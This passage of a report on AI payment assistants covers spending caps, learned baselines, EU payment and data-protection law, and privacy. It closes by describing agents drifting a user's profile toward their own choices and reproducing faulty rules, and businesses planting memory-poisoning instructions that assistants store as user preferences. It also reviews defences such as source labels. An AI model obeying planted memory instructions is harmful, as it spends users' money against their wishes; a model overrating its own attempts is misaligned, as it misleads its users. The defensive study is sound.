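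By 2026 the networks had tested these schemes with real payments, but under controlled conditions. All of Mastercard's card issuers in Europe can support Agent Pay at the network level, according to Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce*, and banks there have completed live purchases with it. The agent made those purchases on Mastercard's own website for events and experiences. Visa's preparation programme for banks began in Europe and has since added partners in Australia, including ANZ and NAB.

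The schemes do not yet share a record of the user's authority. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three companies are trying to connect their schemes. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has also published a draft framework. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) explains that the draft is a basis for discussion rather than a set of rules, and that it concentrates on cases in which a user's intent has to last over time. In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that the framework would give the parties to a card payment access to what the consumer had authorised.

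The published descriptions of these programmes cover limits that the user sets and proof of the agent's identity. Past purchases matter mainly to the bank that issued the card. According to American Banker, a product from the financial technology company FIS lets that bank consider information about the agent along with the card details when deciding whether to approve a payment. A bank could then keep separate baselines for a customer's own purchases and their agent's.

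### The banks' warning

NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank warned on 22 September 2026 that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of privacy. *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, quotes their report: "consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests". Customers feared that an agent would buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scammer, and did not know who would help them if that happened.

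The banks said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protection. They want companies to protect customers' data, disclose when an agent takes part in a purchase and explain how agents make decisions. They also have a commercial interest in the outcome. One risk they listed was that agents would steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection, which would also mean less business for card issuers.

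Another risk on their list, which affects every limit in this section, is that some agents ask for the user's card number and type it directly into a website. A limit attached to an agent's token has no effect on such a payment, or on one the agent makes by logging in to the user's bank account. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have already detected personal agents inside customers' accounts. To prevent losses this way, the bank itself would have to recognise the agent and apply a limit to it.

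The user may also have less legal protection than with ordinary fraud. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, argues in a white paper that the federal rule limiting losses from unauthorised payments may not protect consumers who have given an agent their payment credentials. If so, a hard limit on the agent's spending may be the only certain cap on the user's loss.

### European payment law

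European law already combines fixed limits with a check of the customer's past behaviour. Payment providers must normally require *strong customer authentication* for online payments, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, lists the exceptions. Under Article 18, a provider may skip the authentication for a remote payment if it meets three conditions:

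- The payment is no larger than €500.
- The provider's recent fraud rate is low enough for a payment of that size.
- A real-time analysis finds nothing suspicious, including abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer, an unusual device or an abnormal location.

| Payment up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
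| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same kind, over a rolling 90-day period. The regulation also requires the analysis to consider the individual's previous spending patterns and payment history, among other factors. In this report's terms, the regulation requires a baseline profile and a deviation trigger.

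Suppose the household assistant pays by card, and the provider's fraud rate is 0.05%. A €90 grocery order can go through without authentication if it looks normal. A €200 order from the same shop is also below the €250 limit, but the provider should authenticate the user if an order that large is abnormal for them. The €310 invoice is above the limit, so the exemption doesn't apply even if the user has paid the same company every month for years. The €2,400 payment to the roofer is too large for this exemption at any fraud rate.

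Article 18 does not limit the number of payments, so the provider depends on the behavioural analysis to notice a long run of €90 purchases. A separate exemption for payments of up to €30 requires no analysis of the individual's behaviour, but the provider must keep track of the payments made since the last authentication. It must authenticate the user again once those payments exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit it uses.

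The law also gives providers a reason to use the exemptions carefully. Under the Payment Services Directive, if the payer's provider doesn't require strong authentication, the payer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. A provider whose fraud rate stays too high for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption for payments of that size. Agent developers face no comparable rule when their agents fail to ask the user a question.

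The European system is only a partial model for agents, because authentication establishes who is paying but not whether they want this particular purchase. It was also designed for people. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that panellists at a banking conference said banks had built their fraud defences for humans, not for agents that use a customer's own credentials. An agent that buys train tickets at four in the morning, when the price drops, may look abnormal even though it is doing what the user asked.

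The figures could also change. In November 2025, EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation, which calls for new technical standards on authentication.

### Fixed limits and learned baselines compared

| | Fixed limit | Learned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The user can work out in advance what will go through | The result depends on recent payments and can change from week to week |
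| Audit | The rule and the payment are enough to check a decision | A reviewer also needs the profile as it stood at that moment |
| Set-up | The user or developer has to choose the amounts | The agent collects the data by itself |
| First day of use | Works fully | Has little or no history to use |
| Change in habits | Stays the same until someone changes it | Follows the user, including towards bad habits |

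The difference in auditing is greatest when a user disputes a payment. With AP2, the signed mandates and receipts together show what the user approved and what the agent bought. In the earlier example of a learned baseline, the same €140 order scores 4.0 one week and 2.4 the next. A reviewer can't reconstruct that decision without a copy of the profile from the time it was made.

Fixed limits need less data than a learned baseline but more maintenance. If the weekly order costs €90 and prices rise by 5% a year, the order will exceed a €100 limit in the third year. The assistant will then stop every week to ask about an order the user has always approved. A learned baseline would adjust as prices rose, so the assistant wouldn't need to ask.

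A record of past orders can help the user choose a sensible limit. Suppose weekly orders average €80, with a standard deviation of €15, and follow a normal curve. Ordinary orders would exceed a limit of €95 about eight times a year and a limit of €110 about once a year. Real spending has more large orders than a normal curve, so the true figures would be somewhat higher. An assistant could show the user these numbers and let them decide how many questions a year they would accept in exchange for a lower limit.

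### How people set limits

There is little direct evidence of the limits people choose for agents, but it suggests that they begin cautiously. In a survey by the payment company Ecommpay, reported by IT Brief UK, 50.1% of respondents would not trust an agent with their card details, and 17.8% let agents fill a basket but completed the checkout themselves. Both groups in effect set a spending limit of zero. Yan's participants were similarly cautious and mostly chose "ask" as a standing rule.

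Many users will probably keep whatever limit the developer sets. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies and found that people were considerably more likely to choose an option when it was the default, with an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The effect tended to be larger for consumer decisions. None of these studies concerned AI agents, and a spending limit differs from most defaults because it can interrupt the user repeatedly. Users may keep a limit for years if they rarely reach it, but they are likely to raise or remove one that stops them every week. Most Claude Code users have similarly turned off at least some permission requests.

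A very high default limit would avoid these interruptions but protect almost nobody. If the default were €5,000 per payment, the €2,400 payment would go through, and most users would never discover that they could lower the limit. A limit slightly above the user's normal spending is more useful if raising it for a single purchase is easy for the real user and hard for a thief.

### Questions below a hard cap

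Fixed limits and learned baselines fail in different ways, so an agent can use both in layers. Before each action, it goes through three checks:

1. Does an instruction or an accepted arrangement cover the action? If not, the agent asks the user or does nothing.
2. Is the action within every hard cap? If not, the agent stops, and only the user can approve an exception, after a step-up check.
3. Given the agent's own doubt and the user's history, is the expected loss larger than the cost of a question? If so, the agent asks.

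The user's history enters only at the third step. It can lead to more questions about actions below a cap, but it can never raise the cap. Suppose the user has set a cap of €300 per payment:

| Action | Within the cap? | Usual for the user? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly groceries, €90 | Yes | Yes | The assistant places the order |
| Groceries, €200 | Yes | No | The assistant asks |
| Yearly insurance premium, €480 | No | Yes | The user approves it after a step-up check |
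| Deposit to a new roofer, €2,400 | No | No | The user approves it after a step-up check |

One drawback of this design is that the assistant has to ask about the insurance premium, which the user has paid every year and will almost certainly approve again. But it asks only once a year, and if it waived the cap for familiar payments, those payments would have no firm limit.

The agent acts without asking only when an action is within the caps and also looks normal for the user. The caps therefore limit how much the agent can lose without asking, however wrong its profile of the user's past behaviour is. If passing either test were enough, an error in the profile could allow a payment of any size. The caps also limit the loss when someone deliberately manipulates the profile.

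The guarantee doesn't limit how often the agent makes mistakes within the caps. A €300 cap allows a wrong €118 grocery order every week, and if the profile has learned to treat these orders as normal, neither layer will stop them. A monthly cap would limit the loss, but someone would still have to notice the error.

Spending limits also need updating, and the user's history can inform the change as long as the user makes the decision. If grocery prices have pushed the weekly order above its limit three times in a row, the assistant could propose a new limit of €120 and explain why. Raising the limit should require the same proof of identity as an exception, because a thief would benefit from a higher limit. Lowering it can take one button press, for the same reason that Dakota always allows the removal of a payee.

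The design works least well in an emergency. If a pipe bursts while the user is on a plane, the assistant can't pay a plumber's €600 call-out fee, even though the user would have agreed to it. The user can approve an exception in advance, such as up to €800 for an emergency repair by one named plumber, but that exception is another fixed limit and requires the user to foresee the emergency.

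## The privacy cost of keeping a baseline

A hard cap on spending requires the household assistant to store a single number, while a baseline profile requires a record of whom the user pays and writes to, how much they spend, and when. A longer and more detailed record helps the assistant recognise unusual actions, but it also lets anyone who reads it infer things the user never told the assistant.

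### What the records reveal

The profile might cover a year of groceries, bills, messages and appointments. Regular payments to a clinic suggest an illness, and a monthly donation to a parish suggests a faith. If the user pays a divorce lawyer and starts buying food for one instead of two, a relationship has probably ended. If the weekly grocery order stops in August, the house is probably empty then.

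A deviation trigger adds to the privacy risk because it is designed to detect changes, and changes such as a pregnancy, a separation or a search for a new job are often what people most want to keep private. Even a log of only dates and deviation scores would show when something in the user's life had changed.

In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) examined three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers, but four randomly chosen payments, each described only by the shop and the day, were enough to single out 90% of the people. Knowing the approximate price as well raised the chance of singling someone out by 22% on average. Someone who knew where a colleague had shopped on four days could probably find that colleague's record and read the rest of it. This risk matters most when a provider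 removes names from records and shares them for research, because a profile in a user's own account is already linked to that user.

Language models can also infer facts that no single entry contains. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that a filter had flagged for explicit statements about the writer, such as their age or religion, and had an open model, Llama 3.3, guess the writer's country, gender and age group from the rest. Its F1 score was 0.86 for country (against 0.26 for always guessing the most common answer), 0.76 for gender (against 0.52) and 0.51 for age group (against 0.23). When the model settled on the correct gender or country, the first 5% of the history was enough at least half the time.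 Country was easy to guess partly because Brazilians wrote in Portuguese.

For 212 of the Indian volunteers, the researchers also tried to predict religion and income, and compared chats with search histories. The score for religion was 0.71 from ChatGPT chats and 0.83 from YouTube searches. If about 80% of the group were Hindu, as in India as a whole, always guessing "Hindu" would score 0.71, so the chats may have added nothing. The best score for income was 0.62, from Google searches.

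Wrong inferences can do harm too. The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they wrote about technical subjects, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. If an assistant chose a new user's starting baseline from a guessed age or gender, people who don't fit the stereotype would probably get the most false alarms.

These volunteers donated conversations rather than purchase records, so the scores are only a rough guide to what a spending profile would reveal. There is also little research on this kind of inference. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found that only 5.8% of published privacy work dealt with it.

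A trigger based on the agent's uncertainty about itself doesn't need a long record of the user, and a developer can set its threshold with test tasks. The assistant may still read private emails to do its work, but it doesn't have to keep a copy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists the concentration of personal information in assistants as one of the new risks of agents.

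### Leaks through questions and choices

A profile that nobody else can read may still leak through the assistant's questions. If a user is secretly buying a ring and a shared tablet displays "You have never bought anything from this jeweller. Go ahead?", their partner can find out about it. On a work phone, a warning that the user has never written to this recruiter could reveal to an employer that they are looking for another job. Giving the reason for a question helps the user catch a mistake, but it also informs anyone else who can see the screen.

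The assistant can reduce this risk by showing only "I have a question" until the user unlocks the phone. That doesn't help if the partner knows the passcode or the employer manages the device. For sensitive categories, users could stop the assistant from giving its reasons for asking. The question would then describe the action without mentioning their past behaviour, but they would have less help spotting errors.

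Shops can also learn about a user's usual spending when the assistant pauses to check with the user. If the assistant tells a shop that it must check a €140 order because the user normally spends €80, the shop can adjust its prices. The Agent Payments Protocol keeps the user's limit from the shop for the same reason. A neutral message such as "waiting for confirmation" reveals less, but a shop that quoted several prices could still estimate the price at which the assistant starts checking.

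An agent's ordinary choices can also reveal the profile it holds of its user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines what an outsider, such as a service provider, can learn by interacting with another person's agent. If the agent suggests only vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned a diet, the user is probably vegetarian. The researchers could often infer such preferences through ordinary requests, without access to the user's account or stored data. They found the same problem in research systems, three commercial memory services and a complete personal agent.

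They also tested defences. Two checked each reply separately but still let through about 65% and 90% of what an undefended agent revealed, because replies that are harmless individually can be informative together. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) also notes that leaks of personal attributes can build up over repeated interactions. A third defence held back choices that would have been different without the profile. It reduced the leak further but made the agents less useful, since those were also the choices that suited the user.

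The experiments covered recommendations and actions, not requests for confirmation. A profile used only to decide when the assistant asks for confirmation should influence fewer visible choices than one also used to pick restaurants, so it would probably leak less information.

### Protecting the stored profile

The simplest protection is to store fewer features. To recognise a new payee, the assistant needs a list of familiar account numbers but no record of what the user bought. It can store the list as *hashes*, scrambled codes that it can compare without keeping the numbers. But anyone with a directory of businesses could scramble every entry the same way and look for matches, so the scrambling must also use a secret key.

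Storing coarser data protects privacy less than it seems to. De Montjoye and colleagues coarsened their data until each payment showed only a 15-day period, a group of 350 neighbouring shops and an approximate price. Four payments were then enough to single out fewer than 15% of people, but ten were enough to single out more than 80%, and someone who buys groceries weekly makes 52 payments a year. Coarser data also weakens the trigger. If the profile groups cinemas and casinos under "leisure", the assistant won't notice the user's first payment to a casino.

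Keeping payment records only briefly limits how much data a thief can steal at once, but it also makes rare but regular payments, such as a yearly insurance premium, look new again. The assistant could delete the details of each payment after 90 days and keep only the list of payees for longer. It must also delete any conclusions it drew from those details, because a note that the user is diabetic reveals as much as the pharmacy receipts behind it.

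To track amounts, the assistant can keep a summary instead of a log, deleting each order after updating the average and standard deviation. Summaries of text hide the wording better than the meaning. Li and colleagues cite a test in which storing key facts instead of conversations made it 64% to 76% harder to extract secret strings planted by researchers, with almost no loss of useful memory. But the summary has to contain the user's preference, so the agent's choices can still reveal it. Deleting the log also makes a disputed decision harder to check.

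Storing the profile on the user's device keeps it from the provider. A standard score takes only simple arithmetic, so a phone could calculate it and tell an online service only whether to ask the user. But the agent may still copy parts of the profile into a prompt for a language model that runs elsewhere. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance that Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published in February 2026, describes agents that run locally but keep part of their memory in the cloud. A partner can also search a phone more easily than a company's server.

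Encryption protects a stolen copy of the profile, but the agent has to decrypt the profile to use it. If the provider holds the key, its staff may be able to read the profile and a court may order the provider to hand it over. If only the user's devices hold the key, the provider can store a backup that it can't read. Neither arrangement protects against someone who has the user's unlocked phone.

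### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. A method satisfies it if, for any two sets of records *A* and *B* that differ in only one person's data, and for any group of possible results *S*,

*P*(result from *A* is in *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × *P*(result from *B* is in *S*)

A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. If *ε* is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most 11%. For an average, the usual method is to add random noise with a typical size of

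largest effect one person can have on the average / *ε*

Suppose a developer wants to know the average weekly order of 100,000 households and caps each household's figure at €300. One household can change the average by at most 300 / 100,000 = €0.003. With an *ε* of 0.1, the added noise is typically about €0.03, so the result is accurate to within a few cents.

A user's profile covers only one household, whose data can change the result by up to €300, so the same level of privacy requires noise of about €3,000. With that much noise, the assistant could no longer distinguish an €80 order from a €2,400 payment. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, because differential privacy makes a result nearly independent of any one person's data, while a user's baseline is useful only if it describes that user.

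A weaker version protects single orders instead of whole people. With 50 orders capped at €300, one order can change the average by €6, and an *ε* of 1 requires noise of about €6. The average is still usable, and nobody can learn much from it about any one order. But this version doesn't protect a habit that shows up across many orders, because the limit for a group of *k* orders is e^(*kε*), which for 20 orders is a factor of about 485 million.

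Differential privacy is therefore better suited to the information an assistant takes from other people, such as the population average for a new user or the normal rise in spending before Christmas. The provider could add noise to these figures and send them to every phone, where the assistant would combine them with the user's private history.

### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, behaviour or movements. A baseline profile fits this definition closely. Companies may profile users if they have a legal basis, inform them, and let them see, correct and erase the data. A bank can cite the payment rules that require it to analyse a customer's past spending. An assistant's developer usually has no such rule and needs another basis, such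 as consent. The regulation doesn't apply to people who keep such a record purely for their own private use.

*Purpose limitation* means that a company must collect data for a specific purpose and not use it in ways that conflict with that purpose. ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that companies may define purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. For example, the purpose "to improve your experience" could cover almost anything, whereas "to decide when to ask you before a payment" is specific.

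Under the rule of *data minimisation*, data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The ICO adds that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. This is awkward for a baseline, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which action will be unusual. A developer can respond by testing each feature in the baseline and dropping those that don't prevent mistakes or needless questions. The companies and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access agents should have. Some wanted users to share more data gradually as an agent proved reliable, while others thought that agents need broad access from the start to work well.

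Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion and a few other subjects, including when an agent infers it. A grocery history can therefore become sensitive even if the user never mentions a diagnosis. The ICO advises organisations to assess whether their agents could make and use such inferences, and to consider blocking those inferences. Explicit consent is valid only if users have a genuine choice, for example because the service also works without the sensitive data. An assistant could offer that choice by letting users decline a profile and using fixed limits and its own uncertainty to decide when to defer to them.

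The GDPR also restricts decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The AEPD notes that automating a task doesn't always involve such a decision. Choosing an oat drink clearly has no such effect, and an assistant that asks the user a question leaves the decision to them. But an assistant that refused to pay the rent because the landlord had a new account number could cause serious harm. If the law covered that refusal, the user would have the right to contest it and to have a person review it. The UK has relaxed some of its restrictions on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*.

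The AEPD's guidance, which mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents, recommends human approval for irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. It also recommends designs that avoid profiling the user, which seems to rule out a deviation trigger. Its examples partly resolve this conflict because they involve behaviour that can be recognised as unusual without knowing the user's past, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work or picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Where only the user's past can show that an action is unusual, the developer has to justify keeping the profile.

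The AEPD recommends strict expiry dates for an agent's memory, separate stores for different purposes and users, and an option to turn off long-term storage. In a shared household, separate stores would stop one partner's purchases from affecting the questions the agent asks the other. The AEPD considers activity logs both a safeguard and a danger, because they make an agent's actions traceable but can also become surveillance of its users.

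Regulators are still working out their positions. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists documents from the European Data Protection Supervisor in November 2025, the ICO in January 2026, the AEPD in February and Turkey's authority in March. The French regulator followed with an exploratory note, which Norton Rose Fulbright (2026) reported in August. The ICO's report states that it isn't formal guidance (Inside Privacy, *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*).

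### Reuse for advertising and pricing

A profile kept for safety would also be valuable to advertisers, because it shows what the user buys, how much they usually pay and when their circumstances change. Zaman and Garimella argue that as chatbot companies introduce advertising, they no longer need tracking cookies, since they can infer a user's profile from conversations.

Under the GDPR, a company that wants to use existing data for a new purpose must generally show that the purpose is compatible with the original one or obtain consent. The AEPD adds that the company must inform people before the new use begins. Someone who lets an assistant watch for suspicious payments wouldn't reasonably expect a shop to set prices with the same data. Using the data for advertising or personalised pricing would therefore almost certainly require separate consent, and users should be able to refuse without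 losing the safety check.

Using the profile to improve the trigger is easier to justify than training a general language model on it, because the purpose is similar to the original one. The AEPD lists the reuse of logs to adjust language models among the risks it identifies.

Legal protection is less certain for conclusions about a user than for the records used to reach them. Zaman and Garimella cite the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, who argue that European law gives people rights over the data companies collect but very little protection against what companies infer. The ICO takes a broader view and expects organisations to apply data-protection rules to the personal information their agents generate. A company that separated the safety profile from its advertising systems would avoid much of this dispute.

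### What each kind of data is worth

The household assistant's figures give a rough idea of how much each record saves the user in unnecessary questions, at €0.50 each.

Suppose the user makes 20 payments a month, 2% of them to new payees. An assistant that must ask about every new payee but has no list of familiar ones would have to ask about all 20 payments, which would cost €10. With a list, it would ask an average of 0.4 questions a month, which would cost €0.20.

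Storing the average and standard deviation of past orders saves the user far fewer questions. If orders average €80 with a standard deviation of €15 and follow a normal curve, a standard limit of €100 produces about five questions a year. With these two numbers, the assistant can raise the limit to €125 and almost never ask about an ordinary order.

A history of the products a user has bought mainly helps the agent choose substitutes. Suppose it cuts the chance of choosing the wrong oat drink from 50% to 10%, a wrong carton costs €0.80, and the agent makes ten substitutions a year. The history then saves 10 × 0.4 × €0.80 = €3.20 a year.

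| Record | Estimated saving per year | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| List of familiar payees | €118 | Clinics, lawyers, places of worship |
| Average and variation of orders | €2 | Household size, income |
| Products bought | €3 | Diet, illness, faith, pregnancy |

The first figure is an upper estimate, since few users would tolerate an assistant that asked about every payment, but the list is probably still worth keeping, preferably as keyed hashes on the user's device. The product history is the most revealing of the three and saves little. The assistant could instead look up the last oat drink in the shop's order history when needed, without storing a copy. These estimates leave out mistakes that a record helps to prevent. If someone in the house has a nut allergy, for example, one note about it is worth more than the rest of the product history.

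Two studies suggest that a user's own answers predict their decisions better than other data does. In the study by Wu and colleagues, a user's first few answers improved predictions much more than similar users' answers did. In the smartphone study by Wijesekera and colleagues, a few answers that situational users had knowingly given predicted their decisions better than weeks of observed behaviour did. Both studies were about access to data, so the result may be different for payments.

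The value of a profile also depends on who might see it. For someone whose partner monitors their phone, a readable list of payees that includes a lawyer or a shelter could be dangerous, and no reduction in the agent's questions would justify that risk. Such a user needs to be able to turn the profile off without leaving a visible sign of it.

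## How a baseline can be corrupted and protected

A profile is useful only while it describes the user correctly. Criminals and dishonest companies can distort it, and so can the agent, because everything the agent does for the user goes into the same record as the user's own actions.

### Drift towards the agent's own choices

Suppose the household assistant places every weekly order and tends to pick slightly better brands, so that each order costs €5 more than the average in the record. None of these orders looks unusual. But with an ageing rate of 0.9, each one raises the average by €0.50, and within a year the average rises from €80 to €106. The orders are also so alike that the standard deviation falls from €15 to about €5. An €80 order, which used to be average for this user, is now more than five standard deviations below the average, so the assistant would question it while accepting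 its own more expensive orders.

Orders that the user places limit how far the average rises. If the user places half of all orders, at €80 on average, the overall average settles at about €85. If the user places only one in ten, it eventually reaches €125.

Agents that learn from written notes can get caught in the same loop, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls *error reproduction*. An agent derives a faulty rule from its past tasks, follows it, and later derives it again from the record of what it did. For example, after one urgent order, an assistant might write a note that the user wants next-day delivery, and then pay for it every week for six months. If the user then deletes the note, the assistant can find 26 orders with next-day delivery and write the note again.

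The study compared ways of storing experience, using three language models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents without memory succeeded in 41% of new tasks. The rate was 49% when agents stored only the rules they had derived, 54% when they stored only raw records, and 60% when they kept the records and wrote fresh guidance for each task, which they then discarded. Memory therefore helped, but stored conclusions seem riskier than stored events. The study also found links between old and new rules, which are consistent with old errors being reproduced in new rules but don't prove it.

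Raw records can mislead an agent too. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents imitate the past cases they retrieve, so a mistake in one case can spread to later ones. When the researchers added errors to the memory of a driving agent, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists further examples, including agents that scored their own wrong attempts too highly and then reused them.

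Some memory systems may strengthen the loop. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions and assistants, describes a system in which memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or frequently recalled. In a household assistant, such a rule would preserve the memories the assistant relies on most, even if the user never confirmed them.

### Labelling who decided

Assistants write most of their memories without being asked. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them unilaterally. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95.36%, among 7,051 updates. Dash could trace 84% of the entries to what the user had said, so most were not invented, but even an accurate record of what a user did doesn't mean the user has permitted the agent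 to do it again.

Each entry therefore needs a label showing who decided it, and one action may need several labels. In a grocery order, the user may have chosen the shop and the quantities while the assistant chose the brand and the delivery slot.

| Who decided | Example | Use in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The user, without the agent | An order placed on the shop's website | Counts fully |
| The user, in answer to a question | Approval of a payment to the roofer | Counts for the details that the question showed |
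| The agent, while following an instruction | The brand of oat drink | Does not count, but stays in the log |
| Somebody else | An account number from an email | Does not count until the user or a trusted source confirms it |

With these labels, the average in the first example would stay at €80 and the assistant's orders at €85. If the assistant does all the shopping, however, its profile of the user gets no new data. The assistant could collect some by asking the user to review one order in ten, which would mean about five questions a year, at a total cost of about €2.50.

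### Tampering with stored memory

Outsiders also try to write to the record directly. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts to influence assistants' memories for promotion, for example by telling an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. They came from 31 ordinary businesses, in fields including health and finance, which hid the instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. An assistant that stores such an instruction treats it as the user's own preference. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded, and some of the methods no longer worked when it tested them.

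A developer could make the assistant store less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents that readily save and retrieve memories are better at long tasks, as well as more exposed to tampering. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a filter can be so strict that it blocks every entry or so loose that it misses subtle tampering. *MemPoison* (2026) compared defences that work when an agent saves, retrieves or acts on a memory, and found that no single kind was enough.

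Filters that judge a note by its wording can miss poisoned text from a web page if the agent has summarised it in its own words, because the summary looks like the agent's own harmless note. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, therefore labels each item by its source when the agent saves it: the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an external source. A summary of external text keeps the external label, however often the agent rewrites it.

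The agent can still include external information in an answer, along with its source. But it can't use that information to choose a payee, a recipient or a setting unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user gives one-time approval for that exact action. If an email gives a new account number for the electricity company, a second copy of the email doesn't count as confirmation, but a company register and a confirmation from the bank would be enough.

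In tests with eight language models, earlier defences let through up to 68% of attacks that disguised the source of a memory. Louck's method stopped all of them and still let the models complete the benchmark's legitimate tasks. An automated check of all 3,270 possible states of a small formal model also found no way around the rule. Both results depend on correct labels, so anyone who takes over a trusted tool gains its authority. Requiring two sources limits the damage from one such takeover.

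### How far an outsider can move a profile

Source labels can't prevent every distortion, because outsiders also influence entries the user has approved, as when a shop sets its prices or a supplier sets the amounts on its invoices. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far someone who controls part of the data can shift a profile that keeps learning. Their detector stores the average of past records and flags any record that is further from that average than a fixed distance, the *radius*. Only records within the radius update the average, so an outsider can move it only gradually.

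How gradually depends on the update rule. If a profile starts with *n* records and keeps all later ones, *i* records from an outsider can shift the average by at most

ln(1 + *i* / *n*) radii

Each new record counts for less than the one before. With 100 records at the start, a shift of one radius takes at least 172 more records, and a shift of two takes 639. A profile that forgets old records is much easier to move. If each new record has a constant weight of 1 / *n*, as in an exponentially weighted average, *i* new records can shift the profile by at most *i* / *n* radii. With *n* = 100, 100 records are enough for a shift of one radius and 200 for a shift of two.

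These figures assume that the outsider supplies all the new records. If the outsider supplies only a share *ν*, the user's own records keep pulling the average back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. The two effects balance at

expected shift = *ν* / (1 − *ν*) radii

and the expected shift never exceeds this, however long the outsider continues. Suppose the user's orders average €80 and the assistant asks about any order more than €45 above the current average:

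| Outsider's share of records | Largest expected shift | Average order | Largest order without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 radii | €82 | €127 |
| 20% | 0.25 radii | €91 | €136 |
| 50% | 1 radius | €125 | €170 |
| 90% | 9 radii | €485 | €530 |

Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on traffic to a real web server. For 20 kinds of attack, they calculated that an outsider would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to make the attack look normal. They then simulated one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%. It failed when the outsider controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

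The bound protects a profile only if the user's genuine behaviour stays centred where it was and the detector keeps accepting the user's own records. The first condition fails for someone who has just had a baby. If the average moves so far that normal orders raise alarms and drop out of the record, little is left to pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore limit the false alarm rate. When the rate exceeds the limit, the system restores an older, safe profile and pauses learning. With an outsider's share of 5% and a limit of 0.5%, the largest expected shift is 0.06 radii.

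A busy website can measure its false alarm rate within a day, but at a rate of 0.5%, an assistant that places one grocery order a week would raise only one false alarm in almost four years. It would therefore need a cruder rule, such as pausing updates to the baseline after two false alarms in a month.

The outsider's share also has to be counted separately for each kind of record. An insurer that sends one invoice a year accounts for a tiny part of the user's payments but all of the insurance payments. The formula covers only averages, whereas a single entry can completely change a list of familiar payees.

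Even a perfectly accurate profile doesn't stop a harmful request that already looks normal, such as a false €5 charge from the user's usual shop. Kloft and Laskov leave such requests out of their analysis, along with attempts to cause so many false alarms that people switch the detector off.

### The account thief and the deceived user

Louck's method assumes that only the user controls the approvals. Asking for approval on the screen therefore doesn't stop a thief who has taken over the account, because the thief can give it. If the assistant also learns from the thief's answer, it will see the next theft as closer to the user's normal behaviour.

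An unfamiliar device may be a better sign of such a thief than the payment itself. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* describes how some victims of fake delivery messages gave away their one-time codes, after which criminals logged in to their bank accounts from unfamiliar devices. An extra identity check would fail in the same way if it relied on a code the user could pass on. The assistant should also keep activity from an unfamiliar device out of the baseline until the user confirms it on a known device.

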